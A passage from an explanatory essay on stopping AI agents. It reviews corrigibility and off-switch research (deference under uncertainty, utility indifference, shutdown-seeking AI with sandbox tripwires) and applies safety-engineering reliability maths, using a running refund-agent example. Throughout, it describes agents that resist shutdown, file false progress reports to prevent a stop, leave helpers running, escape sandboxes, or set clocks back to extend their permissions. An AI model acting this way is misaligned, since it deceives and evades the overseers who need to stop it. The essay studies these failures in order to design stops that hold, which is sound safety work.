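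Thorstad also disputes a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that training leaves all reward functions that fit the training data equally likely. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of these functions favour carrying on. Thorstad objects that models generalise from training, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake.

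He is right that the first theorem alone doesn't show that agents will disobey orders. But his reply works only for an agent that already gives enough weight to human wishes, and people need a guaranteed stop most when an agent doesn't. His reply also works only once the agent receives a request. The refund agent gives its false progress report earlier, to prevent a request.

Most stops also have nothing to do with extinction. Thorstad sees a large gap between an agent that doesn't always do what people want and one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. A supervisor whose agent has sent a few refunds to the wrong accounts can't give such a warning. The agent might reasonably judge that her order to stop is a mistake and that finishing the list of refunds would do little harm. Thorstad doesn't expect critics to deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations.

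### Deferring out of uncertainty

An agent that isn't sure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game in which a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to decide whether to switch it off. The robot's only goal is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to her.

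Suppose the refund agent has prepared a batch of payments. It estimates that sending the batch is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Sending it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent instead waits for an overseer who always judges correctly, she will allow a good batch and stop a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so the agent does better by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and that it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

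Real overseers make mistakes. If she misjudges any batch, good or bad, with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.8(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2*e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*.

This beats 4 only while *e* is below one third. The limit also falls as the agent becomes more confident in its own judgement:

| Probability that the batch is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
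| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2*e* | 4% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

The overseer is equally competent in every row. An agent that is certain of its judgement will defer only to someone who never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

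An agent is sometimes right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. But the agent itself estimates both probabilities in the calculation, so if it overrates itself or underrates the overseer, it will bypass her when it shouldn't. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that is less confident than its evidence warrants does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

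Training can also make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better without letting them say that the two can't be compared. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational to the machine, since she may choose differently next time. In the refund example, this would raise the agent's estimate of *e*.

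The game also assumes that asking the overseer has no downside. Even a perfect overseer adds only 4 points to the value of the batch, so if her time is worth more than that, the agent does better without her. She must also be the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the agent might disable the switch, learn what she wants from another source, and then decide for itself.

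*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops a further assumption, that the human knows everything the agent knows. In its example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1.0 is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Code for version 2.0 is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the system.

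If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, because old code can do little harm. So even a helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user sometimes bypasses her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

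Soares and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty still does not let people correct the agent's basic objective. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and it is unsure what satisfies them. It might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist if people tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them. They could correct its beliefs about what satisfies them, but not the programmers' choice of goal.

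Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer to a person as long as that person knows something useful that the agent doesn't. That reason will probably weaken as agents become more capable and better informed, which is also when their resistance would be hardest to overcome. The other designs are meant to make an agent accept a stop regardless of how much it knows.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

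In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a person ready to press the detonator if the AI turns against humanity. A capable AI would try to seize the detonator first. But if it valued its destruction exactly as highly as continuing to run, it would have no reason to do so.

The method is to compensate the agent for what it loses by shutting down. Soares and colleagues add a correction to the value of shutting down:

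correction = expected value if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down if someone does.

If the refund agent expects 10 points from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, the correction is 8. If it comes to expect 20 from carrying on, the correction rises to 18. This solves the problem of the moving reward, and the agent won't give up even a fraction of a point to make a press more or less likely.

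An agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working. Suppose the refund agent writes a helper program, and a version that obeys shutdown commands would take one second longer to write. The agent won't spend that second, because the compensation makes up for anything it would lose in a botched shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish between an agent deciding to obey and the whole system shutting down, including any agents it has created. Here the agent would obey, but its helper would keep sending refunds.

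A stranger problem comes from how the compensation is calculated. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The compensation raises the value of shutting down to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. In general, the agent has an incentive to cause its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues think that basing the compensation on what would have happened without the press might fix this. They consider the neglect of helpers harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself.

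Armstrong's method also requires access to the agent's utility function. A language model has no separate utility function, so developers would have to train it to behave as if it received the compensation.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. His agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in an agent's run. If it will shut down at noon, it prefers finding five facts to finding four, and the same is true if it will shut down at midnight. But it has no preference between shutting down at noon and at midnight, however many facts it would find in each case.

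This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever option was improved even slightly. Someone who can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter usually still can't decide if the carpenter's pay goes up by a dollar. Similarly, the agent has no reason to prolong a run just because the longer one contains an extra fact, so the 30 troublesome pairs disappear.

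Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained agents along these lines in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can make the game last longer by moving onto a button. They scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the game's length, −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*), which is highest when the agent makes every possible length *l* equally likely. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

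Thorstad objects that such an agent can score perfectly and still do poor work. Suppose it can collect 1 coin in a short game or 101 in a long one. A neutral agent plays the short game half the time and averages 51 coins, whereas an ordinary agent would always press the button that makes the game longer and collect 101. Thorstad calls this lost performance a "safety tax". He compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores its influence on the length of the game.

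How much usefulness the agent loses depends on the work. The loss would be large for an agent that has to decide for itself whether to spend another month on a project, and small for one whose operator fixes the working hours. The protection is also incomplete, because an agent with no preference about the length of its run has no reason to resist a shutdown but also no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. Thornley's version of the problem doesn't require the agent to make that repair.

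### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of the kind he considers. In these environments, an agent maximises the total reward it receives over time, and shutting down gives it zero reward for ever. The agent can also tamper with its reward, after which it receives more than twice the highest normal reward at every step. Some situations that people consider catastrophic carry a positive reward by mistake. The result is limited because the proof assumes both the chance to tamper and the mistaken reward, but designers would find it hard to rule out either one.

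His alternative scores the agent separately on five things and weights them in this order:

1. deferring to the human;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding actions that close off future options;
5. doing the task.

The weights, α₁ to α₅, have to be far enough apart. One of Nayebi's conditions is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅,

where *B* is the largest value, positive or negative, that the task score can take. The deference score is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without it, so acting alone costs 2α₁. The most it could gain in return is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2*B*α₅, which the condition keeps below 2α₁. The refund agent would therefore wait for its overseer however often she erred. The total is still a single number, so the design must owe its success to the separate, bounded scores that go into it.

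Benavoli and colleagues also rank obedience above the task, but by an infinite margin. A large enough task reward could outweigh any fixed number of points for obeying a shutdown instruction, so they compare options on obedience first and consider the task only to break ties. The value of shutting down also has to depend on what the person has said, since otherwise the agent might shut down when she wants it to continue. They admit that this dependence is hard to learn from data on people's preferences.

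Strict priority also has dangers. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that people could shut it down. Nayebi's agent has less reason to do this, because it gets the full score for deference as soon as it waits. But it waits before every action, and a supervisor who has to approve 10,000 refunds one by one will probably soon approve them without reading.

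The overseer's mistakes matter more under this design than under any other. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so a perfectly corrigible agent can still do harm on average. In the refund example, a batch is worth 2 if the overseer errs half the time, compared with 4 if the agent ignores her. Nayebi can guarantee no harm on average only if the overseer switches the agent off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown.

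The agent also has to learn the five scores from data. Nayebi shows that the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the combined error in the agent's learned scores and its planning, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the training data. If the agent has learned a slightly wrong idea of what counts as waiting for approval, giving that idea the highest priority doesn't correct it. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can verify the guarantee for an agent that someone has hacked.

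### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer proposes reversing the incentive by giving the AI the primary goal of shutting down and a useful task as its second choice. To keep it from shutting down at once, its designers put it inside two nested sandboxes (isolated computing environments), with the shutdown button between them. They make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one weak enough that any AI with worrying abilities can get out and press the button. An AI without such abilities can't, so it does the task instead.

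If an AI's goal is to be shut down, its designers can set tripwires that it will try to trigger. For example, if they worry that the AI will gain unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a public web page that shuts it down when it visits, and tell it about the page. If they worry about manipulation, they could have it shut down for solving puzzles about other people's thoughts, provided that the puzzles are easier than manipulating real people. These tripwires also work when people fail to notice the danger, or notice it but are tempted to keep the AI running.

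Such an agent has an incentive to get people to shut it down. If the refund agent had this goal, the quickest way to achieve it might be to send money to the wrong accounts until the supervisor pressed the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), who developed a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argue that this problem is not so serious. One remedy is to promise the AI a shutdown once it has done its task reasonably well, so that doing the task becomes the easiest way for it to get shut down.

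Conitzer lists other ways the plan could fail. The AI might delay its shutdown while it prepared, or first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. People might come to depend on the system and then suddenly lose it when it solved a puzzle. They might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, until it held an AI capable of real harm.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which the plan would prevent a dangerous AI. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one. That AI must escape and press the button immediately. Finally, the developers must then stop building stronger ones. He calls these assumptions "rather strong", and the last one depends entirely on people. He presents shutdown as a failsafe to add to other methods,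 not as a replacement for them.

### Whether an outside stop makes this unnecessary

An operator might reply that an agent's preferences don't matter if the stop acts from outside, as it did on Yue's Mac mini. Thornley makes the same point about MuZero, which shuts down whenever people want it to, whatever its preferences. Operators can inspect and test a credential or a power switch, whereas Thornley concedes that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell how general or strong a trained aversion is. None of the designs helps if training produces something slightly different from what the designers intended.

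Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Such a system keeps searching for a way to resist, and its builders have to hope they closed every gap before it finds one. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

An outside stop also depends on someone deciding to use it, and a false progress report can prevent that decision even when the stop mechanism is intact. Someone also has to know where the agent is running. OpenAI, for example, took days to recognise that the agents that had attacked Hugging Face were its own.

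An agent's disposition to accept a stop therefore matters more when it has more ways to mislead its supervisor or move its work elsewhere. If it runs on one known machine with a few narrow permissions, an outside stop is enough. In Armstrong's example, the explosives provide the outside stop, but the AI must also be indifferent to it so that it doesn't go after the detonator. Until people can reliably measure such a disposition, operators can't count it towards a guarantee and have to design the outside stop as if the agent might be looking for a way around it.

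## Stopping when parts of the mechanism fail

An external shutdown mechanism has parts that can break. At Salem Unit 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, two circuit breakers in series supplied the power that held the control rods above the core, so opening either one would drop the rods and shut the reactor down. On 22 February 1983, the water in a steam generator ran low and the protection system sent a valid shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the US nuclear regulator's account of the event, investigators examined why the operator had intervened but did not discover that the breakers had failed, and both failed again on 25 February.

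A stop path's fault tolerance is the number of its parts that can fail without preventing it from stopping the system. According to Lundteigen's *Safety Instrumented Systems* (2026), a group of *N* devices that needs *K* of them to work can tolerate *N* − *K* failures. Salem needed one of its two breakers to work, so it could tolerate one failure. Both failed, and NRC's *Issue 75* traces both failures to the same poor maintenance.

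A plant's safety system consists of sensors, logic that decides on a shutdown, and actuators such as valves and breakers. The stop path for the refund agent has at least six links:

- The sensor is the software that notices wrong refunds. It may have crashed.
- The human is the supervisor, who may be asleep or may hesitate.
- The network carries her order, unless the connection is down.
- The credential service, or login system, confirms that she may give the order.
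- The control software turns the order into commands. Its list of running agents may be out of date.
- The actuator ends the operation. It might be the command that kills a process, the payment provider's function for revoking a credential, or a relay that cuts the power.

In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) recommend that engineers assess the whole path from sensor to actuator, including human and software failures, because the path fails if any link fails. When each link seldom fails, the path's chance of failure is close to the sum of the links' chances. If each of the six links fails one time in a hundred, the path fails almost six times in a hundred, and a perfect kill command would reduce that only to about five.

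Perez examined incidents where someone could in principle have stopped a harmful AI system but nobody did. People mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system when the harm was informational, economic or societal, and the technical means when the harm was physical or the system was agentic.

### Fail-safe design

Chemical plants use shutdown valves that need power to stay open. When the power is lost, a compressed spring closes the valve, whether the cause is a deliberate order, a blackout or a cut wire. This is fail-safe design, in which the loss of power, signal or permission leads to the safe state. Sensors can be fail-safe too. Lundteigen describes transmitters that respond to an internal fault by sending a reading outside the valid range, so that the logic treats the reading as invalid.

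Yue's chat messages could stop OpenClaw only if they reached the program and matched a preset phrase. If Yue's phone battery had died, the agent would have kept deleting emails.

Fail-safe design covers only the faults that its designers foresaw. The breakers at the Salem nuclear plant had relays that were supposed to open them whenever the voltage dropped, which is a fail-safe principle. The signal worked as designed, but the breakers didn't open, and NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) attributes the failure to sticking.

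This design causes more needless stops, because even a brief power cut now shuts down a plant that is working normally. It also assumes that stopping is safe, but an aircraft has to keep flying to the nearest airport. Where a device can't fail safely, Lundteigen recommends backup power and a second means of communication instead. A lost signal should both stop the hospital's dose-checking service and start the fallback.

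### How often a stop fails when someone needs it

A broken kill script usually shows no sign of failure until someone runs it. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure because it prevents the stop and no self-test or alarm reveals it. Lundteigen estimates that the self-tests in safety controllers catch 80 to 99 per cent of dangerous faults, while shutdown valves often have no self-tests at all. People find the remaining faults only when they test the whole function or need it in an emergency.

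The standard measure is the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it from two numbers: the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, λ, and the number of hours between full tests, τ. By time *t* after a test, the probability that a channel has failed is about λ*t*. It climbs from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so on average it is

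λτ / 2.

If a channel develops 2 such failures per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), λτ is 0.0175. The average probability of failure is then about 0.0088, so the stop fails on roughly one demand in 114.

Now add a second channel, either of which can stop the system by itself. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages

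(λτ)² / 3,

or about 0.0001. That is one demand in 10,000, an 86-fold improvement for the price of one more channel.

This result depends almost entirely on the word "independently". A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once, as the bad maintenance did at Salem. The usual model assigns a share β of each channel's failures to common causes and treats that share as a single extra component on which both channels depend:

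((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

With β at 10 per cent, the first term is 0.00008 and the second 0.00088, so the total is about 0.001. The tenth of failures that affect both channels now accounts for nine tenths of the risk, and the second channel has reduced the risk only ninefold. In this model, a third identical channel is hardly worth adding, because it lowers the total only to 0.00088, and further copies would not lower it any more.

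The full formulas in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, also include repair times and the faults that self-tests catch, as The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out. Repairs can greatly increase the chance of failure. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, hidden faults give a pair of channels a 0.00003 chance of failing on demand. Taking both channels out of service for a month whenever one needs repair adds 0.0015 to that chance, about fifty times as much as the hidden faults contribute. Keeping the healthy channel in service during the repair adds only 0.00004.

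The formulas are easy to misuse on AI systems. A failure rate of 2 per million hours means one failure in 57 years for a single channel, so estimating it requires observing many similar devices. A kill script has no steady failure rate, because any update to the software around it can break it. Hauge and colleagues warn that uncritical calculation produces figures that are extremely good but highly unrealistic. The strictest level in IEC 61508 is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, which Lundteigen describes as the limit of what people believe is achievable. Anyone who claims a better figure for an AI stop should have to explain how they got it.

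The arithmetic is still useful for comparing designs. It shows, for instance, that weekly tests would cut the single channel's figure from 0.0088 to 0.00017, and that shared causes of failure deserve more attention than extra copies.

### Two stops behind one login

Suppose the company gives the supervisor two programs for stopping the refund agent, one that revokes its payment credential and another that kills its process. Different teams wrote the programs, and each fails as rarely as the channels above, but both require her to log in through the same page. If the login system is unavailable for nine hours a year, or 0.1 per cent of the time, she can use neither program during those hours. The probability that she can use neither is then 0.0011, rather than the 0.0001 it would be if the programs failed independently. Lundteigen and Rausand treat a shared power supply in the same way, as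 a separate link on which everything else depends.

A shared cloud region, the group of data centres in one area from which a provider runs its services, is a similar weak point. If the agent and its stop programs run in the same region, an outage may stop them all, which does no harm if stopping the agent is safe. It is worse if the agent runs in one region and both of its stop programs run in another, because an outage in the second region leaves the agent running and the supervisor without a working stop program.

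Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that outages are independent of the need for a stop. A single faulty update could both take down the login system and corrupt the agent's customer list.

Shared software is harder to notice than a shared login. Preckshot (1994) explains in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* that common failures became an important issue as these systems came to contain more software. Two copies of a program have the same bugs from the first day, whereas two metal relays wear out at different times. If a strange character in an agent's name crashes one copy of the kill program, it will crash the backup too.

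The second channel should therefore be of a different kind. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* explains that when the automatic shutdown failed at Salem, the manual one still worked because it used separate relays in the same breakers. Plants then added a second automatic mechanism. NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* explains that the old mechanism opens the breaker when its coil loses power, while the new one opens it when its coil receives power. A condition that defeats one is thus unlikely to defeat the other.

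Groot (2025), in *Simplified PFD formulae for complex architectures*, complains that engineers rely too much on software tools and think too little about what β covers. He compares three identical valves to rolling the same die three times. With different devices, a cause that makes the first two fail together may not affect the third, which may leak where the others stick. He therefore applies β twice, so that adding a third channel of a different kind cuts the risk to β² times that of a single channel, or 0.00009 in the example. This estimate is more optimistic than the standard model's, and it holds only if the causes are unrelated. For the refund agent, a switch on the server's power supply might reduce the risk far more than a third copy of the kill program, which would add almost no protection.

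The US federal regulations on blackouts at nuclear plants (in the eCFR) are a good model for a backup. They require an alternate power source to have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the other sources, meaning that a single cause should be unlikely to disable them all. The alternate source must be connectable to the plant's emergency power system but not normally connected to it. An emergency account for stopping AI agents could work the same way, with its own password and hardware key and no link to the company's login system. The company would have to guard the account closely, since anyone with access to it could stop every agent.

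### Voting

When a system has several channels that can vote to stop it, such as sensors or people, the designer has to decide how many must agree. In a one-of-two arrangement, either channel can order a stop, and in a two-of-three arrangement, any two can. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that an arrangement needing *K* votes out of *N* tolerates up to *N* − *K* channels that fail to vote for a stop and up to *K* − 1 channels that vote for one by mistake.

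The table below is based on these assumptions: each channel has the same rate of hidden failures as before and raises a false alarm once a year, clearing an alarm takes a day, and 10 per cent of both kinds of failure have a common cause.

| Votes needed for a stop | Chance of a missed stop | False stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.0088 | 1 |
| One of two | 0.0010 | 1.9 |
| Two of two | 0.017 | 0.10 |
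| Two of three | 0.0011 | 0.11 |

Letting either of two channels trigger a stop (one-of-two voting) nearly doubles the false stops compared with a single channel, while requiring both to agree nearly doubles the missed stops. Requiring two of three channels to agree comes close to the best result on both counts, which explains its popularity, though the company has to pay for three channels. When a self-test shows that one of the three is broken, the logic can switch to one-of-two voting between the others until someone repairs it.

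The share of failures that have a common cause may differ between failing to stop and stopping too early. Lundteigen and Rausand's example is a stuck valve actuator, which can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close too early. For AI monitors, both shares may be large. Three copies of one language model that all read the refund log would probably misclassify the same unusual refund in the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

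False stops also create safety risks. They make people lose confidence in the system, and they put the plant through extra restarts, when accidents are more likely. A supervisor whose monitor halts the refund agent every morning for no reason will eventually look for a way to switch off the monitor.

Sometimes the layout determines how many shutdown devices must work, whatever the software does. Two shutdown valves in the same pipe form a one-out-of-two system, because closing either stops the flow. In parallel pipes, both valves must close, so their chances of failure add up. An agent with working credentials for ten separate accounts is like a system of ten parallel pipes. If each revocation fails 0.88 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one account stays open is over 8 per cent.

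### Permission that runs out

A company can apply fail-safe design to software by giving an agent time-limited permission, which lapses unless a permission service renews it. To stop the agent, the supervisor tells the service not to renew. No stop order has to reach the agent, so the method also works when the agent is cut off. Plant controllers have a small-scale version called a watchdog, a separate component that acts when a regular pulse fails to arrive.

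Suppose each permission lasts 5 minutes and the service renews it every minute. The network fails just after a renewal, as the supervisor orders a stop, so the agent's permission has 300 seconds left. If the clock on the machine that checks the permission is 10 seconds behind the service's clock, the machine accepts the permission for 10 seconds too long, and the agent runs for at most 310 seconds. At one refund every two seconds, that is 155 refunds, or $3,100. The company can calculate this limit in advance, but it could not predict how long the agent would run if stopping it required an order to cross the broken network.

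The same rule stops agents that have done nothing wrong. If the permission service goes down for 6 minutes, every permission runs out before it returns, and all the company's agents are idle for at least the last 50 seconds. A one-hour permission would outlast this outage, but an unreachable agent could then make another 1,805 refunds, worth $36,100. The right duration depends on how much damage the agent can do per minute and how much harm an interruption causes. It may be a few seconds for an agent that trades shares and a day for one that sorts photographs.

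Running two permission servers makes outages rarer but can make stopping an agent less reliable. If either server can renew a permission, the order to stop has to reach both, because a server that missed it would keep renewing. Using three servers and requiring two to agree to each renewal avoids this problem. The system can then keep agents running when one server has crashed, and can stop them even if one server missed the order.

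The payment provider is a better place to check the permission than the agent's own machine. A credential that expires after 5 minutes by the provider's clock stops working then, whatever happens on the agent's machine. If the agent program checks its own permission, a bug or a deliberate change can remove the check, and an agent that can set its machine's clock back can extend its permission indefinitely. A lapse can still interrupt a refund halfway, so the company also needs the recovery program described earlier.

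### Off-switches inside chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) applies time-limited permission to the chips that run AI models, so a chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. This is meant to keep thieves, smugglers or a secret project from using large numbers of advanced chips without authorisation. The design does not depend on an "off" signal because nobody can reliably send one to a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection.

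Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and manages its own permission in four steps:

1. The block generates a large random number, called a nonce, and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. An authoriser, perhaps a regulator, signs a licence for that nonce with a secret key.
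3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If it is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on. Each licence fits only one nonce, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The block counts operations instead of hours, so it has no clock that the owner could set back.

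The large number of blocks is meant to reverse an attacker's usual advantage of needing to find only one weakness. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them, and repeat this on each chip. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

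Ten thousand identical blocks would also share any design flaw, which is the β problem again. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip. These would use different signature methods, including some that resist quantum computers, and some designs would use no cryptography. If any faulty block can spoil the chip's calculations, the chip is in effect a one-of-10,000 voting arrangement, which is very unlikely to miss a stop but very prone to false ones. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly locking, about one chip in a hundred would lock every year. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but thinks chipmakers can manage this as they do with other components.

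The design mainly aims to stop a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Stopping a state that holds the chips, and may have helped make them, is a more ambitious goal. The design is secure only if every useful path through the chip passes through several blocks, the factory has not added a back door, and the signing keys stay safe. To check for back doors, inspectors would have to take apart and photograph a sample of chips. A thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key, giving each batch of chips a different key, and having the authoriser keep backups in several places.

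Chips take years to design and build, and replacing older chips, which would lack these blocks, would take years more. Leading chip designers would have to cooperate. Each round of nonces sends about 10 kilobytes out of the data centre, and operators of isolated sites may fear that the channel could leak secrets. Foreign buyers would also have to trust that nobody could misuse the blocks to shut down or spy on their machines.

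The switch is also slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that chips can keep running through network failures, which means an AI system could go on working for days after the authoriser refused to renew. The basic design also doesn't distinguish a refund agent from a weapons project running on the same chip, although Petrie hopes that later versions could license particular models or tasks. The switch might be useful for halting work at a stolen data centre, but it doesn't help a supervisor dealing with 155 wrong refunds.

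An off-switch that covers much of the world's AI would be an attractive target. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list open questions about how to protect one from hackers and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other AI systems. They also ask how widely AI could spread before an off-switch is no longer feasible.

### Failures that someone causes on purpose

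The formulas for the probability of failure on demand rest on assumptions that suit worn relays. Lundteigen and Rausand name two of them in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, that the channels are identical and that they fail at random at a constant rate. Because the formulas use an average, they also assume that the need for a stop arises at a time unrelated to the fault.

In 2017 attackers broke all three at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They entered through its computer networks, reached the safety system and installed malware known as Triton. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the malware gave them complete remote control of the safety controllers and could have caused serious damage and deaths if the plant had entered an unsafe state. Because of bugs in the malware, several controllers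 detected an anomaly and shut the plant down automatically, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

The plant's fail-safe design worked, but only because the attackers had made a mistake. No failure rate could have predicted the outcome. An attacker can leave the stop intact through every test and disable it just before causing the harm. An attacker who gets into one controller will also try the same method on the others, so β can rise from 10 per cent to nearly 100.

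Suppose an adversary has a probability *q* of disabling all the channels before it does anything that calls for a stop, and that otherwise the channels all fail with a probability of 0.001. The stop then fails with a probability of about *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.001. If *q* is 5 per cent, this is about 0.051, and adding more channels of the same kind hardly reduces it. Nobody has a good way to estimate *q*, which depends on the adversary's skill as much as on the equipment.

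An AI agent can be such an adversary, and it starts from inside the company's systems. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control from cases where an AI works against human control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, because disconnecting the systems involved from each other ends the problem. For adversarial cases, he recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic measures, because an adversary adapts to the response.

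Nor does the agent have to be hostile: one whose task is to free memory on a server may simply close the monitoring program.

The stop path therefore has to be independent of the agent it stops. IEC 61508 similarly requires that an accidental fault in another system not prevent the safety system from working. The rule for an agent should be stricter, so that nothing it can do with its tools, credentials or outputs can prevent the stop. The company can check each link in the stop path against this rule. The monitor should read the payment provider's records rather than progress reports, which the agent writes itself. The agent's credentials should not allow it to change login accounts or network settings. The control software and the permission service should run on machines where the agent has no account, and the payment provider should enforce the revocation.

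The FBI's advice for industrial plants applies fairly directly to AI stop systems. It recommends isolated networks for safety systems, locked cabinets for the controllers, and one-way gateways that let data out but not in. It also recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever someone turns the key that allows changes to a controller's program. A company could likewise require two people to approve any change to its stop software and notify the supervisor each time.

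Complete independence is rarely practical, even in industrial plants. Lundteigen describes offshore platforms where the ordinary and emergency shutdown systems close the same valve. This can be acceptable if each system has its own device for moving the valve, and the emergency system can still close it when the other's device fails. Similarly, the company can let two stop programs act on the same server if neither depends on the other to reach it.

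Independence is hardest to keep when the agent's job is to maintain the company's software. A coding agent that can update the permission service controls whether it can be stopped, and a reviewer who approves its changes without reading them provides no protection. An AI monitor may also lack independence if it runs on the same model as the agent. An email that misleads the agent may then mislead the monitor too, even if the two run on separate machines with separate logins.

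## Systems spread across many machines and owners

The company runs the refund agent's program on a server it rents from a cloud provider. The program calls a model on the model developer's machines, and the payment provider moves the money. Each firm can halt only part of the work.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six sites where someone can halt a running agent. For the refund job, they work out as follows:

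| Site | What a halt achieves | What continues | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model produces no new refund requests | The program carries out requests it already has | The model's developer |
| Tool interfaces | The program loses the payment tool | The program may retry or find another route to the same account | The company |
| The program's server | The agent's loop ends | The model serves other customers, and the program can start again elsewhere | The company or its cloud provider |
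| The model's servers | The model answers nobody | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | The model's developer |
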